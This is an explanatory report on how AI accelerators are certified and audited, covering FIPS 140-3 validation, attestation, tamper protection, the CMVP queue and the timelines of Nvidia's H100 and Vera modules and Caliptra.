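# Security certification and compliance auditing for AI hardware

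## What certificates, audits and device checks each show

Security certification of AI hardware means testing AI accelerators, or the security parts inside them, against a published standard. An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), that runs the arithmetic of AI training and use. Compliance auditing means periodically checking an owner's records, sites and machines against stated rules on how many accelerators the owner holds, where they are and how the owner runs them. Device checks use secret keys inside the chip to let a distant party confirm what the chip is and which firmware (built-in, low-level software) it is running.

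People want this assurance for different reasons, so evidence that satisfies one of them can be worthless to another. A government department wants to protect its data from theft. A company that rents accelerators from a cloud provider wants protection from the provider's staff. An export-control official wants to know whether a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still in Malaysia.

### Inside an accelerator

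*What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all such chips.

The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of fast memory sit beside it in the same sealed package and hold the AI model and the data in use. The chip also contains small security processors, separate from the arithmetic units. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how these work on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU. One processor checks firmware before it runs, another manages the chip's resources, and a third decrypts incoming data and, according to Nvidia's patents, has sole access to the chip's identity key.

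The package sits on a circuit board, and the board sits in a server with ordinary processors, network links and a management controller, a second, smaller computer that lets technicians update firmware, read temperatures and switch the power remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn in Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that unauthorized access to this controller could be catastrophic. Nvidia therefore blocks the controller's routes to customer data when the GPU is in confidential mode, a setting that shields a customer's work from the machine's operator.

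### Hashes, signatures and secure boot

Almost every check on these parts uses the same few tools. One is the hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash, so two parties can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is any good or that the key hasn't been stolen.

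A device key is a private key that belongs to one chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, the factory burns it permanently into fuses. Secure boot uses the manufacturer's signature instead. At power-on, unchangeable logic checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next, and so on. On the H100, the host computer supplies the firmware, and a security processor confirms Nvidia's signature before starting it.

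Each layer in this chain depends on the one beneath it. The bottom layer is the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and starts the checks on everything else. Nothing on the chip can check the root of trust, so someone outside has to examine its design. Laboratories do this as part of certification.

Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot also cannot show that firmware is free of flaws, or that the manufacturer has not since withdrawn it. An old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Attestation is used partly to close this gap. The device signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and a verifier compares it with approved values.

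### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Is the design sound? Does this unit match that design? Is the unit where its owner declares it to be, and is it running as declared?

Certificates, audits and device checks provide nearly independent information about a chip. A smuggled accelerator can be a perfect copy of an excellent design but be in the wrong country. A flawed design gives every faithful copy the same vulnerability, including copies that are exactly where the inventory lists them. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuitry, can be present in a chip whose design passed every review and whose owner keeps accurate records.

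| Form of assurance | What the assessor examines | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory validation | One submitted version and its documents | The design meets the standard, inside a stated boundary | Whether a delivered unit matches; where it is |
| Design and firmware review | Design documents and source code | Reviewers found no serious flaw left unfixed | Whether a delivered unit matches; where it is |
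| Attestation | A signed statement from a running device | This unit holds a genuine key and runs approved firmware | Design flaws; hidden circuit changes; location |
| Manufacturing and tamper checks | Factory process, circuitry, seals | The unit matches its design and nobody has opened it | Design flaws; location |
| Fleet audit | Records, sites, serial numbers, sometimes timed replies from devices | Units were where the owner declared, on that date | Design flaws; circuitry; later movements |

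The attestation row is the easiest to over-read, because attestation bears on two of the questions but settles neither. A correct signature is good evidence that the chip came from the manufacturer's production line, since only the manufacturer's chips should hold the signing keys. It is much weaker evidence that the circuits are unaltered, because an altered chip may still hold a genuine key and sign a correct-looking statement. Attestation also reports how the device is running but not where it is, and an owner might declare both.

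The upper two rows of the table concern a product type, and the other three concern individual units, or sometimes a batch. This difference runs through the whole subject. A certificate for a product type covers a version number. It does not cover serial numbers, and no laboratory has seen the particular board that a buyer unpacks. A vendor can even, under certain conditions, list several hardware modules on one certificate, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.)

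Type assurance can be so narrow that a security patch falls outside it. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that when a vendor repairs a flaw in a certified product, the old version keeps its validation and the repaired version has none until a laboratory tests it. NIST still strongly recommends patching. Operators who patch may therefore run safer but uncertified firmware for months, while those who leave the flaw in place remain certified.

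Someone has to check the delivered device to confirm that it matches the certified type. NIST's *Hardware Security*, an overview of the agency's work on chips, describes a prototype in which computer makers stored information about each machine's components inside the machine, and buyers used software tools to confirm on delivery that the parts were genuine and unaltered. This helps protect against substitution in transit, but it depends on the maker having recorded the components accurately.

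### Who stands behind a certificate

The most important scheme here is FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, which sets four levels of strictness. A cryptographic module is the hardware, firmware or software inside a stated boundary that a validation covers. Before 1995, each government office judged encryption products for itself, with no common requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). The two governments then set up a joint body, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), to judge products once for all offices. US law now requires federal agencies to use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, and Canada recommends that its departments do the same.

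Trust passes along a chain with four links:

- The standard. FIPS 140-3 adopts two international documents, one listing security requirements and one listing tests. The test document breaks the requirements into individual assertions, and under each it states what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do.
- The laboratory. A private company tests the module, reads its documents and source code, and writes a report. A US accreditation programme inspects the laboratory, and its testers must pass an exam of about a hundred questions.
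- The validation body. CMVP staff review the laboratory's submission, send back questions and, if satisfied, issue a certificate and add the module to a public list.
- The buyer. A later edition of the rules, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, leaves it to the buyer to confirm that the version purchased is the validated one, and that the module's boundary suits the purpose.

Buyers probably give too little attention to the module's boundary. The vendor sets it, and a module may be a whole product or just one component. An accelerator can therefore contain a validated module without being validated itself.

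The buyer relies on the certificate, but the vendor chooses and hires the laboratory that tests the product. Each laboratory sets its own prices, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). The laboratory also pays the government's review fee, which NIST lists in 2026 as $16,000 for a full submission at the lowest level and $19,000 at the highest, up from a range of $8,000 to $10,000 in late 2019. The buyer presumably covers both charges indirectly, through the price of the product. A single accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the government's fee for reviewing an entire product type is comparable to the price of one unit.

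A laboratory has an obvious reason to be lenient when its customer is the company whose product it is testing. To limit this, the rules bar a laboratory from testing a module that it helped to design or build, or in which it has a financial interest, and NIST penalises laboratories that submit modules that fail the requirements. A laboratory that finds a failure may, however, work with the vendor to fix it before submitting the module. This improves security, but a buyer looking at the list of validated modules cannot tell whether a product passed at once or after several repairs.

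### Why nobody inspects every device

The plainest obstacle to inspecting individual devices is how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the start of 2026, the world's cumulative stock of AI computing power already equalled more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Outsiders do not have an exact count because chip companies do not consistently disclose sales, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. By comparison, the CMVP had about 15 staff and 236 modules in its review process in autumn 2025, according to Lawlor (2025), a speaker from a testing laboratory. Those staff were reviewing reports on product types, not inspecting individual devices.

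Random sampling works for common faults but not for rare ones. If an inspector could recognise every bad chip, and one chip in a thousand were bad, a random sample of about 3,000 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, almost regardless of the size of the fleet. But if an opponent had altered only ten chips out of 800,000, the same inspector would need a sample of about 207,000 for the same chance.

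Inspectors cannot be certain what circuits a chip in service contains. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and to examine its circuits directly, a laboratory has to open the package and strip the chip layer by layer. This destroys the chip, so the units inspected this way are never the ones put into service. Non-destructive methods are slow or incomplete. According to NIST, measuring how much a chip leaks secrets through its power consumption takes millions of recordings, and some techniques meant to prevent hardware Trojans have no agreed measure of how well they work.

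Secrecy also makes chips harder to check. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that a chip designer sends the factory detailed files describing the chip's physical layout. An inspector who wanted to confirm that a chip matched its design would ideally compare the silicon with those files, but designers have strong commercial reasons not to share them. Gu and colleagues found only one open-source component in the H100's confidential-computing system and had to infer much of the rest. Nvidia's patents and an Nvidia presentation disagreed on which processor produces the attestation report. Accredited laboratories do see vendors' source code, which gives certification an advantage over outside research, but they see it under confidentiality rules, so the public gets their conclusion without the evidence.

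Finally, many of the machines are abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving nearly a fifth elsewhere. An inspector needs the consent of the owner or the host government to enter sites abroad. US officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds an AI chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

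### Three opponents

Whether a method is good enough depends on who is trying to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier study from the same think tank, CNAS, distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Three types of opponent roughly match these settings, and each requires different evidence.

A careless operator may let firmware go out of date, move a rack without updating the inventory, or leave a security mode switched off, all without meaning to deceive anyone. Ordinary audits and attestation should catch most of these mistakes, because the operator will hand over its real records and allow the device checks to run.

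A smuggler wants working chips in a forbidden place and will lie about where they are. In one case CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. A certificate would have been irrelevant, and an attestation would have been accurate, since the chips were presumably genuine and in good order. The inspection correctly checked where the chips were, but its result was out of date once they left. Smugglers of this kind depend on there being no second inspection, and they have little reason to open a chip, since damage would ruin the goods.

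A state with laboratory access can keep a chip indefinitely, open the package, probe the circuits and try to extract the device key. It may also be able to place people in the supply chain. A key stolen from one chip would let other equipment sign statements in that chip's name. Current products do not claim to resist such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and the H100 does not encrypt its on-package memory because Nvidia assumes in its threat model that opening the package is impractical. That assumption is fair for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but poor when the chip's owner is the opponent and has years to work on it.

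CNAS suggests chips that show lasting marks of any tampering as an intermediate step. These could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical effort to develop adequate hardware security for governing exported chips.

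## How FIPS 140-3 validation works

A vendor that wants a FIPS 140-3 certificate starts by defining the module's boundary, which can enclose as little as one block of circuitry inside a much larger chip. The CMVP calls such a block a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. Kioxia, Micron and Samsung had sub-chip modules in testing or review in November 2026, and makers of AI accelerators can use the same route. Since February 2026, a vendor may put several of these blocks on one certificate under certain conditions, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), a running record of changes to the CMVP's guidance.

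A narrow boundary gives the laboratory less to examine, which presumably saves the vendor time and money, but the certificate then covers less of the product the buyer gets. The vendor sets out the boundary in the security policy, a public document that describes what the module contains, does and leaves out. For modules under US arms-export rules, the security policy stays confidential, and NIST publishes little beyond the certificate number, type, level, dates and laboratory.

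### Requirements and levels

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. A series of NIST publications modifies or replaces parts of both. Geomys, the company behind the Go programming language's cryptographic module, calls the standard "basically an empty pointer" in its newsletter *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026). The company attributes this arrangement to how painful it is to revise an ISO or FIPS standard.

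ISO published a new edition of 19790 in 2025, but the CMVP still appears to apply the 2012 edition, as corrected in 2015, and the 2017 edition of the test document. NIST specifies these editions in its May 2025 management manual, and a year later Geomys still described the 2012 text as the one in force.

The ISO standard sorts its requirements into eleven areas:

- module specification: the boundary, the algorithms and the modes of operation
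- interfaces: the ports through which data, commands and keys pass
- roles, services and authentication: who may do what, and how they prove who they are
- software and firmware security: how the module checks its own code
- operational environment: the operating system under the module, if it has one
- physical security
- non-invasive security: resistance to attacks that read secrets from outside, for instance from power consumption
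- management of sensitive security parameters: how the module creates, stores and erases keys and passwords
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance: the vendor's design records, version control, delivery and user guidance
- mitigation of other attacks: any further defence that the vendor claims

Requirements rise through four levels. The differences are easiest to see in authentication and physical protection.

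| Level | Authentication | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | By role, such as administrator or user | Opaque casing or coating, with seals or surfaces that show tampering |
| 3 | By individual identity | Strong casing or hard coating; opening a cover or door erases the secrets; safeguards or tests for abnormal voltage and temperature |
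| 4 | By individual identity, with more than one factor | An envelope that detects penetration and erases the secrets, or a hard coating that resists removal; built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and against deliberately induced faults |

Tamper evidence, which starts at Level 2, means opening the device leaves visible marks. Tamper response means the device erases its secrets when someone opens it. The difference matters most when the owner may be the one tampering. An owner who breaks a seal on purpose won't report it, so the seal is useful only if an inspector comes back to check it, whereas a device with tamper response erases its keys without anyone watching.

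Voltage and temperature appear in the table because an attacker can sometimes make a chip misbehave by pushing it outside its normal operating range. At Level 3, the vendor can build in a protective response or have the laboratory show that the module stays secure under such conditions. Level 4 requires the built-in response.

A module's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any area that applies to it. A chip with a hard, tamper-resistant coating but only role-based authentication would get Level 3 for physical security and Level 2 overall. Apple's recent entries in the CMVP's queue are labeled "SL2/PHY3", meaning security level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. These modules have no certificates yet, so the label gives the levels Apple is aiming for. Because the overall level can understate physical security, a buyer worried about tampering should look up the physical-security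 rating.

### Algorithms and random numbers

The algorithms inside the module need their own certificates before the laboratory can submit its report. A related scheme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, catches errors in the arithmetic by running each algorithm on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the known correct answers.

The CMVP separately examines the entropy source, the process that supplies the module's unpredictable bits, because even correctly implemented cryptography fails if an attacker can guess the keys. Geomys's newer Go module, for example, uses small irregularities in the processor's timing as its source, which has its own certificate. Physical sources, such as circuits that pick up electrical noise, may be more predictable in a hot server than in a cool laboratory. NIST strongly recommends that vendors evaluate physical sources under several operating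 conditions, and will require this from 2027.

### In the laboratory

The vendor gives the laboratory its documents and either ships the module or prepares it for testing on the vendor's premises. Testers then work through the tests in ISO/IEC 24759 and record a separate answer for each. If those tests don't fit an unusual product, the laboratory can ask the CMVP for a ruling, and ISO/IEC 19790 remains the final reference.

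Many modules offer algorithms that the two governments have not approved. A customer may need an old algorithm to read old files, or a new one that NIST has not yet adopted. The standard permits this, but the vendor has to separate approved services from non-approved ones, and the module has to indicate when it is performing an approved service. The certificate covers only the approved services. Operators decide whether to use only those, and they often have reasons not to. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) reports an unnamed sales engineer's claim that more than 90% of one vendor's customers for FIPS-enabled key-storage devices run them with FIPS mode switched off. That is hearsay about one company, and the true share could be very different. The validation process would not reveal it, because the CMVP does not monitor how customers use modules.

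Geomys offers a setting that makes Go programs reject non-approved algorithms, but advises against using it in production because it causes crashes by design.

FIPS 140-3 requires a module to keep testing itself after laboratory testing ends. At start-up, the module checks that its code is intact. Before first using an algorithm, it runs a stored example and checks the result against the known answer. It also tests new key pairs and checks that firmware comes from an authorised source before loading it. If a test fails, the module must stop its cryptographic work. Self-tests are good at finding corrupted memory or broken circuits but poor at finding design errors, because a flawed design can pass its own tests every time. In one certified YubiKey (a small security key), the self-tests themselves caused a flaw.

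### Review and certificate

The laboratory sends the CMVP its report and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. NIST collects its fee, and staff skim the report for common problems, a step they call triage. If they find any, they return the report to the laboratory. Otherwise, the report waits for reviewers, who send the laboratory one combined set of comments. The laboratory answers, sometimes after more testing, and the exchange continues until the reviewers are satisfied. After both sides do a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the entry.

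If the laboratory leaves comments unanswered for 90 days, NIST puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it can drop the module from the queue. NIST can also drop a module that has not finished within two years of entering review. If a module is dropped, the vendor has to restart the process and pay again.

Laboratories collect penalty points for poor submissions. A laboratory gets five points for submitting a module with a security failure or for misrepresenting a module. If it reaches 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation. A laboratory could therefore submit two modules with security failures in two years and stay below the threshold. To keep laboratories in practice, the CMVP also requires each one to submit at least two reports a year after its first year.

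Published entries in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register that NIST keeps up to date, are short. Certificate 5581, for the Go module, is typical. It gives an overall level of 1 and marks physical security as not applicable because the module is software. It also lists the approved algorithms with their certificates, and an expiry date of 12 November 2031. A caveat restricts the validation to approved mode and gives no assurance about keys that the module receives from outside. This would matter to someone who generated keys on an unvalidated machine and then loaded them into a validated one.

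For a software module, the security policy also lists the operating systems the laboratory tested it on. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) points out that running the same code on an unlisted system takes it outside the tested configuration, even where the rules let the vendor or user vouch for it.

### The queue in November 2026

Laboratories were testing 226 modules on 28 November 2026, according to the CMVP's list of modules under test (NIST, 2026), and 181 more had gone to the CMVP by 26 November, according to its list of modules in process (NIST, 2026). The list of modules under test is weaker evidence because appearing on it is voluntary, NIST calls it "a marketing service for vendors", and its oldest entries date from March 2024, although the management manual provides for removal after 18 months. Some product names appear on both lists,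 so adding the totals may count a few products twice.

The second list gives the stage that each module has reached. Eight vendors' entries are hidden, and the other 173 divide as follows.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Fee payment | NIST billing and the laboratory | 3 |
| Corrections after triage | Laboratory | 13 |
| Waiting for review | CMVP | 13 |
| Under review | CMVP | 69 |
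| Answering comments | Laboratory | 51 |
| Checking the answers | CMVP | 20 |
| Final check | Both | 4 |

More than a third of these modules were waiting on a laboratory to respond, often because the laboratory needed something from the vendor. One Cisco router module had been with its laboratory since January, well past the 180-day limit, so the CMVP evidently does not enforce that limit automatically.

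Waiting times before review seem to have fallen sharply. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module on sec-certs, a site that archives NIST's lists, shows that the module waited 250 days from June 2025 and then took only 91 more to reach the final check. By late November 2026, nine of the 13 modules waiting for review had waited less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix drives, had waited since 2025, and the list does not include the reason. The total has also fallen, from the 236 that Lawlor reported in autumn 2025. Fewer submissions cannot easily explain the fall, since the number of modules under test has been fairly steady. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) gives 218 for February, and another snapshot gives 233 for June.

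NIST attributes much of the progress to interim validations, which it says have "greatly ramped up" processing, according to the programme's overview page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Since June 2024 the CMVP has issued these validations to modules submitted before 2024, with certificates valid for two years instead of the usual five. On the same page, NIST says it expects automated handling of reports in a standard format to reduce the backlog further. NIST also published a draft guide to automating more of the review and took comments on it until June 2026, according to *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a ThreatCluster news summary.

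Faster government review shortens only part of the process. Apricorn's Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted storage device, was already on the list of modules under test in November 2024. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the device shows that it reached the CMVP around the end of March 2026, and Apricorn (2026) announced its Level 3 validation on 10 September. Testing and preparation took about 17 months, and the CMVP's review took less than six. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Hurst counts about 19 months from the release of version 3.5 in April 2025 to the certificate in November 2026.

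Delays this long hold back new algorithms in particular. OpenSSL 3.5 added ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst had collected by December 2026, only 23 covered either one. Hurst notes that browsers already include such algorithms as standard, so unregulated users have had them for some time, while organisations that must use validated products have had few to choose from.

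Fees probably have little effect on the pace of validation. Canada charges nothing. NIST charges a fee for a full submission, $5,500 to validate an entropy source, and an extra $3,000 to $4,000 if a full submission takes unusual effort to review.

### Expiry and the end of FIPS 140-2

A full certificate stays active for five years, after which the CMVP moves it to a historical list. US agencies may keep using a module on that list if they judge the risk acceptable. The CMVP can also move a certificate to the list early if NIST withdraws approval from one of the module's algorithms or if the module contains another module whose certificate has lapsed. A chip maker that builds a supplier's validated block into its own module therefore depends on the supplier to keep that block's certificate current.

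Revocation is more serious, and agencies have to stop using a revoked module. The rules treat data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted. This legal convention is sometimes technically absurd, since good encryption doesn't weaken when a certificate lapses, but it explains why vendors put up with validation.

The largest expiry so far came on 21 September 2026, when the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, reached the end of their active life. The two standards had overlapped since September 2020, and the CMVP had stopped taking new products under FIPS 140-2 by April 2022. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on the day of the expiry, agencies can keep these modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. Two identical devices can therefore have a different standing depending on whether an agency put them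 into a system before or after the expiry.

### When the vendor patches the firmware

A patched version needs a validation of its own. How long that takes depends on the size of the change, and so does NIST's fee:

- A fix for a publicly catalogued vulnerability, or a change that does not affect security, costs $2,500. The CMVP reviews these in separate queues that it expects to move faster.
- An update that changes less than 30% of the module's security features costs $5,500. It waits in the same queue as new modules.
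- A larger change needs a full submission at the full price.

Vendors can also add some fixes while a module is still under review, and the CMVP encourages laboratories to send updated versions when the queue is long. This spares the vendor a second review right after the first.

Certified code can lag months behind newer versions, as happened with the Go module. By 6 May 2026, Geomys had a certificate for version 1.0.0 and had submitted version 1.26.0, which added a new entropy source, ML-DSA and safety improvements. A certificate that appears to cover the newer version followed in mid-November. For those six months, anyone who had to run certified code was using the older version.

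The device cannot check whether its firmware has a certificate. Its loading test confirms only that an update is authentic, so an authentic patch passes whether or not it has been validated.

NIST, its Canadian partner and the laboratory investigate any reported flaw in a certified module. The two governments can then revoke the certificate, add a caveat or leave it unchanged, and may also alert the body that accredits the laboratory.

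### Outside the scope of the tests

The laboratory tests the module and very little around it. According to 808bits, the things left out include the application that calls the module, the access controls around it, the key management policy and the people who hold the operator cards. If the module in an AI accelerator were a small security block, the arithmetic units, high-speed memory and links to other chips could also lie outside the boundary. A flaw in those parts might expose a customer's model without involving anything the laboratory had examined.

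Validation also gives no direct evidence that the factory built each unit honestly. Under life-cycle assurance, the laboratory checks how the vendor controls versions and delivers the product, but it does not compare units from the production line with the design. It also may not run every physical test on every model. Where similar models share a certificate, NIST accepts a reduced set of tests for the differences between them, and in September 2025 it issued guidance on reusing earlier physical test evidence, which is sensible for honest vendors with many similar models.

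None of the standard's eleven areas covers where a module operates, who owns it, how the owner uses the device or what computation it protects. An accelerator with a Level 4 module would encrypt data from a prohibited training run as securely as data from a permitted one.

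## FIPS 140-3 applied to AI accelerators

Nvidia's H100 GPU holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446, at Level 2, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is a certification consultancy that worked with Nvidia on this certification. The H100 is the best available test of how well a scheme written for encryption devices works for a large AI chip.

Corsec's announcement omits the module's boundary, hardware and firmware versions, approved functions, operator roles and exclusions, and refers readers to the security policy on NIST's site. The public queue records don't contain these details either. The module has the same name as the product, H100 Tensor Core GPU, but the name doesn't show which parts of the GPU are inside the boundary. Anyone relying on the certificate would need to read the policy to find out whether the laboratory tested a particular part.

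The overall level means that the H100's physical security must reach at least Level 2, which requires tamper evidence but not tamper response. The H100 may exceed this minimum, but the overall level would not show it.

Corsec's product description of the H100 also mentions three features that let it "securely accelerate workloads": confidential computing, the splitting of one GPU among several customers, and the switch system that joins many GPUs together. The description is not evidence of which services the certificate covers, so it doesn't establish that all three were validated.

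### How long the H100 took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 |
| 22 February 2024 | Date of the H100's entry on the list of modules under test |
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell, the next generation |
| Mid-September 2025 or later | The H100 is still under test |
| 24 July 2026 | The CMVP is reviewing the laboratory's report |
| 25 July 2026 | The CMVP is checking the laboratory's answers to its comments |
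| 28 or 29 July 2026 | The CMVP issues certificate 5446 |

The last date is an inference from the certificate's number, 5446. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the testing laboratory atsec, gives 28 July as the date of certificate 5445, for a Red Hat module. Certificate 5450 belongs to a key-storage device from Thales TCT, which announced its validation on 29 July, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*. The numbers in atsec's list rise with the dates, so certificate 5446 almost certainly dates from one of those two days.

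The H100's certificate came about 29 months after its first listing, which sec-certs dates to 22 February 2024. A later sec-certs snapshot still lists the H100 as under test, alongside an entry dated 16 September 2025, so the module was with the laboratory and Nvidia for at least almost 19 months and with the CMVP for at most about ten and a half. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) for 24 July shows the module under review, and the next day's snapshot shows it one stage further on, only three or four days before the certificate.

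Nvidia announced Blackwell two years after the H100, and less than a month after the H100 was added to the list. Validation alone took longer than the two years between those announcements. By the time the H100 received its certificate, Nvidia's planned launch window for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, had already opened.

Part of the delay came before testing began. NVIDIA (2022) published the first product brief for the plug-in-card version of the H100 on 30 September 2022, about 17 months before the module appeared on the list. Nvidia's reason for waiting is not public. Submitting the module earlier would presumably have shortened the delay more than faster government review, since the CMVP had the module for little more than a third of the 29 months.

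The certificate still has some practical value, because data centres keep accelerators for years after newer ones appear. The H100 reached the CMVP too late for a two-year interim validation, so its certificate should run for the usual five years, to July 2031, if nothing ends it early. But an agency that bought H100s in 2023 will have run them unvalidated for most of their useful life.

### The whole chip or a block inside it

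The next Nvidia module in the queue had a narrower name, the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module. Vera is the server processor that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin GPUs, and PSC probably stands for Platform Security Controller, Nvidia's name for a security processor on some of its earlier chips. If so, this module is a block inside Vera, and its validation would not directly cover the Rubin GPU.

The module went through the early stages quickly. According to sec-certs, it joined the queue on 21 August 2026, spent four days on fee payment and 22 days waiting, and entered review on 16 September. It was still in review on 6 November. By 26 November, the list NIST displays contained no Nvidia entry.

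A certificate is probably the best explanation for the module's absence from the list. The module had been in the queue for only about three months, too short for the CMVP to drop it as stalled. Nvidia could also have withdrawn it or asked NIST to hide the entry, and eight entries on the list were hidden that day. No public source confirms any of these explanations.

Vera has no certificate, but it was reviewed closer to its release than the H100 was. Nvidia planned to start selling Vera in the second half of 2026, at about the time the government was reviewing its security block. The H100 had been public for almost two years before it appeared on any list.

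AMD routinely validates the security coprocessors in its server and laptop processors, with a separate certificate for the coprocessor in each processor family. atsec lists the certificate for Genoa, a server processor launched in November 2022, with a date of January 2025. The certificate for Genoa's successor, Turin, launched in October 2024, is dated October 2025. The gap between launch and certificate fell from about 26 months to 12. This is consistent with a familiar block getting easier to validate each time, but the CMVP's queue was also changing over the same period, and two chips are limited evidence.

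Some companies sell the root of trust by itself. Rambus designs ones that other firms build into their chips, and atsec's list includes several of these at Level 2. A small chip designer can start from a design that a laboratory has already tested.

Accelerators already contain parts that would suit a narrow cryptographic boundary, such as the security processor that checks firmware on Nvidia GPUs. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, developer documentation for a Linux graphics driver, describes how the driver starts secure boot by sending this processor a single message with the firmware's location, its signatures and the start-up settings. The processor has one function and few interfaces, so a laboratory could test it far more easily than the whole chip.

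The two approaches suit different buyers:

- Whole accelerator: the certificate is for the thing the buyer orders, and the physical-security tests apply to its actual casing. The drawback is that more firmware lies inside the boundary, so more updates need a new submission.
- Security block: the vendor can test it early, reuse it in later chips and change the rest of the accelerator freely. The drawback is that the buyer has to work out how keys and data travel between the block and everything else.

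A validated encryption block can be enough for a federal agency that only has to use validated cryptography, if all the encryption the agency relies on happens inside the block. It is less useful to a company worried about theft of its AI model, because the model has to leave the block decrypted before the arithmetic units can use it.

Neither approach covers the whole machine. According to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, confidential computing on an H100 also needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor, specific operating system versions on both the host and the customer's virtual machine, and separate attestation software. A certificate for the GPU covers none of these, and each could have its own flaws.

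### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as an open-source root of trust that a company can build into its own processor or accelerator, so that the industry could share one security block. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware, whereas Nvidia and AMD keep most details of their own security processors private.

The Caliptra block contains a small processor, circuits for encryption and signatures, and a store for keys that firmware can use but cannot read. When the chip powers on, Caliptra first runs unchangeable code that derives the chip's identity from a secret in its fuses and checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra then records hashes of the other firmware that starts on the chip, and can sign a statement about them for a remote verifier.

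Caliptra's designers had FIPS 140-3 in mind. Caliptra tests its algorithms against known answers before using them, and its firmware has commands to repeat the self-tests, report the module's version and erase its secrets. A chip maker that built these functions from scratch would have to show a laboratory that each one worked. With Caliptra, many chip makers can submit nearly the same design and documents, and a laboratory that has tested it in one chip should find it easier to test in the next.

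A certificate for Caliptra in one accelerator would be useful background for another, but it could not simply transfer. Each chip maker supplies the fuses that hold the secrets and the physical noise source behind the random numbers. A noise source can behave differently in another company's silicon, so it needs its own evidence. The chip maker also writes the software that communicates with Caliptra and decides what happens if a check fails.

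No displayed entry in either of NIST's lists for late November 2026 has Caliptra in its name. This is weak evidence that Caliptra hasn't been submitted, because a chip maker could have used a product name instead. An outside security review of the code is separate from FIPS validation and checks for different things.

### Modules for cloud providers' own chips

Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI accelerators, and all three have modules in the scheme. The modules with recognisable names protect the equipment around the accelerator. NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers modules under test, includes two from Amazon's Nitro family, one that encrypts storage traffic and one for networking. Nitro cards handle networking, storage and security for Amazon's cloud servers. The CMVP is reviewing a Microsoft cryptographic library for a data-processing unit, a chip that moves data around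 a server.

A customer's model passes through such parts on its way to an accelerator, so validating them is worthwhile, but that validation does not cover the accelerator itself, where the data is readable.

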